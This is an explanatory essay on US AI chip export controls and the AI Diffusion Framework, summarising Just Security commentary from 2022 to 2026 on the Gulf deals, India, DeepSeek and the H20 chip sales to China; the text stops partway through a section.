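# Just Security's commentary on AI chip export controls and the diffusion rule

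## The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and Just Security's coverage

US export controls on AI chips forbid companies to send certain powerful processors abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and issues the licences. BIS imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025 it extended chip licensing to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Framework (the "diffusion rule"). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Lawyers, former officials and researchers disagree about whether these controls slow China down and what should replace the diffusion rule. Some of them have made their arguments in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security.

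Just Security began in September 2013, and since 2018 its home has been New York University's law school, where it is part of the Reiss Center on Law and Security. In *Broadening the Conversation*, a profile from the law school, Orey (2022) describes contributors who include professors, former officials, military lawyers and people from countries that US policy affects. Both editors in chief at the time had worked as lawyers in the Obama administration. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Just Security* page calls the forum editorially independent, and a notice in Policy Commons' *Just Security* entry attributes the views on the site to their individual authors. The forum therefore has no institutional position on chips, and most of its chip articles come from outside experts.

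Chips appear late in Just Security's dated archive of AI articles. The earliest title about a chip rule is Sam Winter-Levy's "The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework", from January 21, 2025. Later articles follow decisions in Washington, covering AI deals with Gulf states in June 2025 and chip sales to China in September and December 2025. Between June and August 2026, Just Security published several articles on the government's AI exports programme, India, chipmaking equipment and, again, the Gulf.

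The archive lists no article devoted to the October 2022 or October 2023 chip rules. Just Security did cover the 2022 rule in *New US Semiconductor Export Controls Signify Dramatic Shift in Tech Relations*, but that article is missing from the archive. When BIS released the 2023 rules on October 17, Just Security was about to open a symposium on AI governance, and the archive lists nothing on chips that month.

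### How an export control works

BIS gives each kind of sensitive item on the Commerce Control List a classification number and one or more reasons for control, as Kannan and Rizvi (2022) explain in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*. The number and reasons together determine which destinations require a licence, so the same chip may need a licence for export to one country but not to another.

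Licence requirements also depend on the buyer and the intended use. BIS maintains an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need extra licences to supply them. An exporter who knows that an ordinary component will go into a Chinese supercomputer may also need a licence that the component would not otherwise require. Officials judge each application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of approval", which favours the applicant, or a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS will normally refuse.

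These controls apply only to items subject to US law. Blank Rome's *Silicon Curtain* lists four categories: items in the United States; items of US origin, anywhere in the world; foreign items containing more than a minimal share of controlled US content; and foreign items that are the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. The foreign direct product rule covers the last category. Under it, a chip made in Taiwan with no American parts can still need a US licence if its maker used US software to design it or US-derived equipment to produce it. Without this rule, a Chinese company could order an equivalent chip from a foreign factory.

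### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put AI chips on the control list for China and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also raised human rights concerns about the use of AI to track and surveil citizens. The rule covered civilian buyers too, partly because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard for a seller to tell which purchases will end up in a weapons programme.

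US strategy went further than the rule's stated purpose. Kannan and Rizvi quote a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, dropped the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A control can widen the general lead even if it fails to keep a given chip out of a military laboratory, and the reverse is also possible, so judging whether it meets each aim requires different evidence.

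The main control covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing power score of at least 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers processed. It later called this measure total processing performance (TPP).

Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip of the time, shows how the sum works. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

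312 × 16 = 4,992

That is just over the limit, and the A100's link speed of 600 gigabytes per second met the other condition exactly. The multiplication stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting a different number format. The A100 does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. If formats give different products, BIS uses the highest. It excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

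Besides chips, the rule restricted chipmaking equipment, widened the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Just Security's article on the rule calls the restriction on Americans "hardly an export control at all", because it can apply where no product or technology leaves the United States. The article cites press reports that manufacturers in China were already removing Americans from key positions.

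The same article predicts a significant short-term effect on trade, but says the longer-term effect depends largely on whether allies adopt parallel restrictions. Washington had coordinated its controls on Russia with other governments that year, but it announced the China rule alone, and allies with advanced chip industries could fill any gap.

### The A800 and the October 2023 repair

The first gap was in the text of the rule. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing only the links. Its A800, made for the Chinese market, kept the A100's TPP of 4,992 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence under the new chip entry.

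Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. The A800's slower links hampered that sharing, but each chip could still calculate as fast as an A100. The A800 was also lawful, because Nvidia had designed it to fit under a public threshold.

The October 2023 update aimed to curb such workarounds, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old chip limits with simpler ones that did not depend on link speed. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, which brought the A800 under the controls.

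BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Otherwise a buyer could have assembled the same power from many smaller chips, each below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more now fell under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a licence even though its TPP is well below 4,800. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For some chips, BIS created an exception that let exporters notify it instead of applying for a full licence. Nvidia later built the H20 to stay under these limits.

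In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries to stop chips from passing through them to China, though most applications for those countries had a presumption of approval. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS worried that Chinese firms would set up data centres abroad and train their models there. It warned chip factories that an order from a company with such a headquarters or parent for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needs a licence.

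### Control by letter

BIS published these rules and took comments on them, and it changed the chip limits partly in response to the 43 comments it received on the 2022 rule. It can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The 2022 rule included this power in its new section on supercomputers, which allows a senior official to give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a site on national security law, such a letter imposes the requirement immediately and avoids the delay of public rulemaking.

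Letters to companies have been part of chip policy from the start. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) notes that restrictions on Nvidia and AMD became known on September 1, 2022, five weeks before the public rule. BIS wrote to Nvidia again in 2025 about products for China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

On June 12, 2026, BIS used a letter to restrict access to AI models rather than chips. It told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), this included the company's own employees, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models entirely because it could not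 reliably screen users by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and the models returned on July 1.

Brian Egan (2026) analysed the order for Just Security in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, three days after it arrived. At that point, the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons. Egan is a former legal adviser to the State Department and a partner at the law firm Skadden. He has closer ties to Just Security than most of its authors, since Skadden's *Brian J. Egan* page lists him as a member of its advisory board.

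Egan thought the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's rules. Commerce fairly regularly uses letters under that act to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before imposing public restrictions. Egan objected to the scope of this letter. Earlier letters dealt with specific counterparties, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and applied to models that had previously faced no export restriction. By contrast, both the 2022 and 2023 chip rules exempt "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

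Egan was right about the statute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. One is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence by notice where it sees a risk of military-intelligence use. Egan had described a different ground, a finding that an activity may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

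The factual case for the order is weaker. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. Egan mentions speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply chain risk in February, but offers no evidence that this was the motive. Egan called for public guidance on what the threat was, how a company could remove it and whether other models posed it. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

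There are serious reasons to impose controls quickly. In 2023 BIS defended imposing them before taking comments by pointing out that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A private letter can also close a gap like the A800's before a company has built a business on it. But the stockpiling argument concerns physical goods headed to a known rival, and it applies poorly to an order that shut off a service for American users too. It also doesn't justify keeping the reasons for an order secret once it is in force.

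J. Benton Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), which Just Security published on June 8, four days before the letter, also discusses secrecy and discretion. It criticises a different measure, President Trump's executive order on AI from earlier that month. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides by a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers are then expected to give the government access 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. The administration presented the scheme as voluntary and as a balance between innovation and national security, worked out with industry.

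Heath argues that calling the arrangement "voluntary" obscures its real effect. A "chokepoint" is a place in an economic network whose holder can decide who gets access. Heath argues that the administration governs by controlling chokepoints, which lets it reward allies and punish opponents while avoiding ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts. Leading AI firms might welcome the arrangement because privileged access would protect them from smaller competitors. Heath thinks it resembles chip export controls, except that those rest on statutes and carry civil and criminal penalties.

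The Anthropic letter removed that difference within a week. Heath had written that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing on AI models without a new law or an existing statute to invoke, and Commerce found an existing statute. The letter strengthens Heath's point about discretion but weakens the account of the system as relying on companies' willing cooperation. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released new models first to what it called a "small group of trusted partners". It described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a framework for future releases.

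## The AI Diffusion Framework and the deals that followed it

Seventeen months before the Anthropic letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control advanced AI models through a long public rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. The framework dealt with large numbers of chips going to countries other than China, whereas BIS had designed its earlier chip rules to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China.

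BIS reasoned that developers need big clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, so it could influence where those models were trained by limiting where the clusters could go. It also wanted to stop diversion, and cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS accepted that foreign companies would find valuable uses for AI, and that US developers might need data centres abroad to stay ahead.

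### What the rule required

Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but the exceptions sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 allies, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass them on improperly. The existing near-ban stayed in place for China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes, about two dozen according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. All remaining countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), formed a middle group with limits on their chip imports.

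Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. To see what that means in chips, take Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

This matches the 50,000 "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip most often used for AI) per country in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because the cap measured processing power, it allowed fewer chips of each new generation. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same cap would have covered about 22,000 B200s.

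BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. The cap was not the only way to get chips, however:

| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
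| Approved national operator, per country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this exception, especially those from universities and medical institutions. Buyers had to certify that they had not exceeded the annual limit, and exporters could not use the exception for sales through distributors. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

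BIS reserved the largest quantities for data-centre operators that passed a detailed review. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which allowed it to build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of the other countries. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, which gave them a separate allowance for each country where they operated. BIS set that allowance at roughly what the leading developers would have needed 12 months earlier.

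In return, operators had to meet security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists rules on ownership, supply chains, personnel and cybersecurity, including compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval.

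The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns during training that determine its answers. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, this was the first control on the weights of closed frontier models, meaning the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. It applied to closed models trained anywhere in the world with at least 10²⁶ operations, if the developer had used chips subject to US controls. BIS would normally refuse a licence to send these weights outside the favoured countries, though US and allied companies could store their own weights in most of the world under strict security. BIS was stricter with weights than with chips because a thief can copy weights instantly and nobody can recall them. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one. Foreign customers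 could still use the controlled models over the internet.

### Winter-Levy's case for keeping the framework

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assessed the rule a day after President Trump took office, in Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework*. Winter-Levy considered it a "comprehensive and adaptable framework" and thought its main innovation was to turn access to chips into leverage. Washington had already tried this with the UAE, whose leading AI company, G42, gained access to US chips only after selling its stakes in Chinese firms and removing Huawei technology. The rule offered similar bargains to the whole middle group. It also discouraged US companies from moving their largest data centres to the Gulf, where energy is cheap but governments do not always share US interests.

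Winter-Levy acknowledged that the rule would impose compliance costs and had angered friendly governments. The rule split the European Union, leaving Poland and some other members in the middle group. It might also give countries a stronger long-term reason to find computing power elsewhere.

Nvidia and Oracle made that last risk their central objection. They argued that the rule would drive most of the world towards Chinese suppliers, and called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both had money at stake, since the rule threatened Nvidia's expansion abroad and Oracle's planned data centres in Malaysia. But critics who did not sell chips had the same worry. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) warned that pressing countries to choose between Washington and Beijing could strengthen China's position.

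The rule's defenders replied that China had little to offer these countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States leads in AI development and chip design and must keep that lead (TechRadar, *Nvidia says latest US restrictions on China AI chips will ‘stifle competition’*). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a similar case that April, calling compute America's "most defensible advantage" (CNAS 2025). Winter-Levy argued that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone for export.

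Production figures from that period support the defenders. According to public reports, China produced about 200,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was expected to produce about 400,000 of that chip and its successor in 2025. The first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved just 3,000. However, Nvidia's argument was also about how buyers would behave over many years, which can't be judged from figures for 2024 and 2025, and the rule never operated long enough to test it.

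Winter-Levy advised the new administration to build on the framework and use it for bargaining. Trump could offer India, Israel or Poland a better tier in exchange for concessions, or change the conditions for approved operators. If Trump scrapped the rule, the administration would soon need another way to close the gaps in its China controls without blocking US exports. In May, Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins developed this advice for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), recommending a revised tier system with better terms for those three countries and stronger action against smuggling.

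### A rescission without a repeal

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and said a replacement would follow. The administration argued that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, while a more open approach would help innovation, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Officials also derided the rule as too complicated. Nvidia welcomed the decision.

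The government had apparently still not formally repealed the rule 14 months later. Its Federal Register entry, listed under the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), showed no repeal in July 2026. The entry linked to a planned measure called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" and to a docket titled "Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". No new worldwide system of tiers and caps had replaced the old one either. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the rule as "now defunct", which is accurate in practice, although an unenforced rule is easier to revive than a repealed one.

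The October 2023 controls remained in force, so exporters still needed licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The middle-group countries that those controls did not cover avoided the new requirement.

### The Gulf deals

Trump toured the Gulf the same week and announced large AI deals there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy examined them in *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* (Just Security, June 2025). According to the press reports they cite, the United States would let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would receive a fifth, and the rest would go to US companies operating at a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of AI computing power, starting with 18,000 chips.

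The campus could eventually hold 2.5 million B200s, or about 90 billion TPP by the calculation above. That is 114 times the diffusion rule's cap for a whole country, though this overstates the change because chips owned by approved US operators would not have counted against the cap. G42's own share is a fairer comparison. As an approved operator, G42 could have had up to 5.06 billion TPP in the UAE by 2027, or about 140,000 B200s. At 100,000 B200s a year, it would pass that limit in the second year.

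The administration argued that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not. Supporters added that the deals would bring in Gulf capital and tie Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to American technology. Opponents objected to putting critical infrastructure under authoritarian governments that share only some US interests. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it was too early to say which side was right, because the government had not disclosed many of the terms, including the security conditions, who could use the data centres remotely and the penalties for violations. They also warned that leverage could shift to the Gulf governments once the chips arrived. Washington could withhold future licences, but a Gulf government could freeze its payments or even seize the chips.

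Their main proposals concerned the United States itself. If companies could build quickly in the Gulf, they would have less reason to press for faster permits and more electricity at home. The administration could require big cloud companies to keep a large share of their AI chips in the United States, much as the diffusion rule had, or release later batches to the Gulf only as construction at home kept pace. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* was more optimistic about bargaining abroad and suggested making continued access to chips conditional on commitments from the Gulf states.

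Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had foreseen that officials wary of China might slow the licences, and approvals did come slowly. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* dates the first reported licences to October 2025. In November Commerce authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. As a condition, the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

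### The AI Exports Program

The administration also created a programme that could, in principle, serve any friendly country. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* explains that Trump ordered it in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages of American AI, which bundle chips, models, data systems, security software and cloud services. Companies form consortia and apply to the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Pillsbury, those selected receive diplomatic help, priority attention for export licences and referrals to government lenders.

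Supporters of the programme argue that other countries will build on either American or Chinese technology, and that early sales are hard to reverse. The US Export-Import Bank said in announcing its AI financing that the programme will help American companies "compete and win". America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards will spread with the products, but also calls for rigorous and consistent security rules to prevent diversion.

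Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil accepted the program's strategic logic in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in June 2026, shortly before the first bids were due. They noted that Chinese firms could combine the few chips they had available for export with other infrastructure and state support, as they had done with 5G networks. But they complained that the government had left the strategy to the applicants. Commerce's call for proposals named no target countries and explained the four factors Commerce would use to judge the national interest in fewer than 70 words. It began with consortia that assemble a full package before they have a customer, and postponed those formed to meet a particular buyer's needs.

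Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted Commerce to apply an "additionality" test to check whether a deal would happen without government help. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys from American companies. It is a poor example of winning over a contested market, though one project does not prove that the whole programme will subsidise sales that would have happened anyway.

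They also thought the programme could deter the governments it was meant to attract, because adopting a US-branded package may look like depending on the United States. France, for instance, hosted its government Health Data Hub on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible US access to the data, and eventually moved it to a domestic provider.

They proposed that Commerce publish a list of priority markets, explain its criteria and ask each applicant what was blocking the deal. Companies would find most of the opportunities. In rare cases where a foreign buyer needed assurances that only a government could give, US agencies would turn the buyer's needs into a request for bids and let the buyer choose among American suppliers. They also wanted support to depend on customer checks, cybersecurity and anti-smuggling measures.

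Others shared parts of this diagnosis. CNAS (2025) had already recommended spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver on its own. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) warned that Commerce's wide discretion in choosing consortia could, at least in theory, allow cronyism. But additionality is hard to apply because, as Winter-Levy and Tawil admitted, the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business.

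### India and the cost of unpredictability

In Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability…* (July 2026), McKenzie Cromer examines the new approach from the perspective of India, a partner without a special deal. The United States has called India a "Major Defense Partner" since 2016 and is developing maritime surveillance and autonomous systems with it, yet the diffusion rule put India in the restricted middle group. Cromer argues that case-by-case decisions replaced the rule after the administration dropped it. BIS lost a fifth of its staff in a year, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, personally controlled much of the licensing without published criteria, and approvals that used to take weeks took months.

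Cromer thinks this uncertainty is changing how Indian defence companies design their systems. They are writing "chip-agnostic" software that runs on older or domestic processors, so that a decision in Washington cannot cut them off. This could make joint operations harder, because translating data between systems would take too long for drones from the two countries that must react to each other within milliseconds. Cromer recommends faster and more transparent licensing, starting with the proposed BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026, and a clearer definition of what a Major Defense Partner can expect.

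Cromer's argument is weakest on AI chips themselves. In 2018 the United States moved India into Country Group A:5, the export rules' list of its closest partners, and the October 2023 chip controls exempt countries in that group. With the diffusion rule unenforced, an ordinary Indian company should not need a licence to buy Nvidia's chips. Cromer also names no Indian buyer that BIS has refused or delayed. Slow licensing can still hurt India's access to other military technology, and Indian companies had good reason to hedge in 2025, because the diffusion rule issued that January capped India's chip imports and was dropped four months later.

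The administration can point to continued cooperation with India, which joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, and signed an AI partnership with Washington in February 2026, according to ORF America's *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*. But the paper also describes disruption from the administration's struggle to promote AI exports while keeping controls on them.

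### The UAE joins the favoured group

On July 14, 2026, Commerce moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 too. Until then, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42. The change let Emirati companies buy advanced chips without individual licences or the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. Andrew Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy criticised the decision in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

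According to Leber and colleagues, officials probably wanted to revive the stalled investments, reward the UAE for its support in the war with Iran, and perhaps keep an influential country on the American side. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, which would give Washington more oversight. But Leber and colleagues found no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. They also point to business ties between the Trump family and G42's royal owner, the UAE's national security adviser, who bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the family's cryptocurrency venture before the November 2025 approvals. That timing raises a reasonable suspicion of a conflict of interest but does not establish that the investment caused either decision.

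The security concern is that a Chinese-owned company may be able to use the chips remotely without buying them. It still needs a licence to buy them, even in the UAE, because of the 2023 rule on company headquarters. But the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres were conditions of the old export licences, and they no longer apply to chips sold without a licence. BIS returned to remote access in a separate rule in November 2026.

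Leber and colleagues doubted that the UAE could use its new freedom quickly. Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the Gulf, and Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. They modelled a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

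The article objects that Washington gave up control over compute without asking for enough in return, though it doesn't set out a detailed alternative. In January 2025, Winter-Levy had suggested that Trump could offer countries a better tier as a "carrot" in negotiations. The UAE got the better status, and Israel and Saudi Arabia now have reason to ask for the same.

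## Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

In December 2025, a month after Commerce approved large chip shipments to the Gulf, the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell China a far stronger chip than the rules had allowed since 2023. Opponents of such sales argue that more compute lets a country build better AI and run more of it. They also argue that China cannot make enough good chips itself, so American chips would add to its total, and that its armed forces can use AI. Their case depends on all three claims. If China could supply itself, for example, a ban would mainly cost American companies money.

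### DeepSeek and the compute argument

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with about 150 employees, seemed to show that compute mattered less than Washington had assumed. It released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had also reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3, a model on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4, while American executives had spoken of costs in the hundreds of millions.

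Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim disputed this reading in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published on February 3. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, which the American figures probably included. The saving was also predictable. Pilz and Heim estimate that better algorithms halve the cost of training a model of a given ability about every eight months:

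cost after *t* months = original cost × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

After two years the cost falls to an eighth, before counting any gains from better hardware. They calculated that, on these trends, the final training run for a model like GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025, so DeepSeek's figure was unremarkable. They were less sure about R1, which DeepSeek offered at about 4 percent of o1's price, and acknowledged that the company might lead in efficient reasoning.

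They mainly argued that efficiency gains help everyone who has chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, but a rival with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000. The smaller company catches up with last year's models while the larger one builds better ones. Reasoning models also improve when they spend longer on a question, so compute matters after training too.

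Heim, a researcher at RAND, developed the argument a day later on the Just Security podcast with Keegan McBride of the University of Oxford and Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor who had worked at Google and Meta. Wagner agreed that compute still mattered, but gave more of the credit to DeepSeek's engineers and working culture. Heim pointed out that soon after R1's release DeepSeek stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number, and took this as a sign that it had run short of chips. This is plausible, although a company might restrict sign-ups for other reasons.

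DeepSeek was a poor test of strict controls. According to Heim, it had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before any controls existed, and for a year after the 2022 rule Chinese companies could legally buy workaround chips that were nearly as good. McBride added that the government updated its rules six months to a year late and that smuggling was easy. A weakness of this defence is that supporters of controls can explain away almost any Chinese success by saying that the chips got through.

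Heim also predicted that China would keep producing good models, since training one competitive model takes far less compute than training ten and serving billions of people. The controls would instead limit how many models China could train, how long those models could work on a problem and how many people could use them. McBride expected Chinese companies to struggle to offer their models worldwide.

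The models of 2026 fit the first part of that prediction. DeepSeek acknowledged that its V4-Pro fell short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about level with the best public models from early in the year. Estimates in The Cipher Brief put the best open Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. That is a short lead after almost four years of controls, but some of China's progress may depend on American models. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS (2026) describe Chinese campaigns of "adversarial distillation", in which developers gain unauthorised access to American models and use them to improve their own.

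McBride's expectation has fared worse. In the year to August 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Heim assumed that a country needs its own chips to serve users abroad. But when a company publishes its model weights, users can supply the chips, so a shortage in China does little to stop the model from spreading.

### Chip supply and military use

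China is still short of chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because compute will then run AI researchers and AI workers as well as train models. An analysis from CEPA, a think tank, says that compute is now the deciding factor and that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips available to the American side. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap the controls caused, since American companies might have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway.

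The shortage may not last. The historian Chris Miller has estimated that almost every year since 2014, China has invested roughly as much in semiconductors as the entire US CHIPS Act, about $53 billion. If that spending succeeds, a ban on American chips will matter less.

Evidence about military use is harder to interpret. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and the centre's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a rapid push to bring AI into the armed forces. The requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether it can use it. Sam Bresnick, also at CSET, read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that their authors worried about falling further behind the United States. Bresnick told Lawfare that they also saw obstacles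 to developing the separate parts of an AI-enabled weapons system. The Cipher Brief's article adds that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months in models gives little battlefield advantage.

It is also unclear how much the PLA needs controlled chips. In Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, McBride and Dean Ball discuss a Reuters report that Chinese researchers, some with PLA links, had adapted one of Meta's freely available Llama models for military purposes by 2023. The researchers didn't need their own large training cluster to start from such a model. Chip controls could still limit the PLA if it wanted to run many powerful AI systems at once, for instance to search intelligence data or carry out cyber operations. The military case for controls is therefore stronger for large quantities of chips than for small ones.

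### The H20 and H200 reversals

The H20, which Nvidia built to fit under the October 2023 limits, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2,368. Press reports put its sales to China at up to a million a year. On the podcast, Heim called the chip weak for training but competitive for running finished models, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory. The H20 has high-bandwidth memory. Heim also noticed an inconsistency in US rules, which since December 2024 had stopped China from buying this kind of memory for its own AI chips but still let it buy the memory inside an H20.

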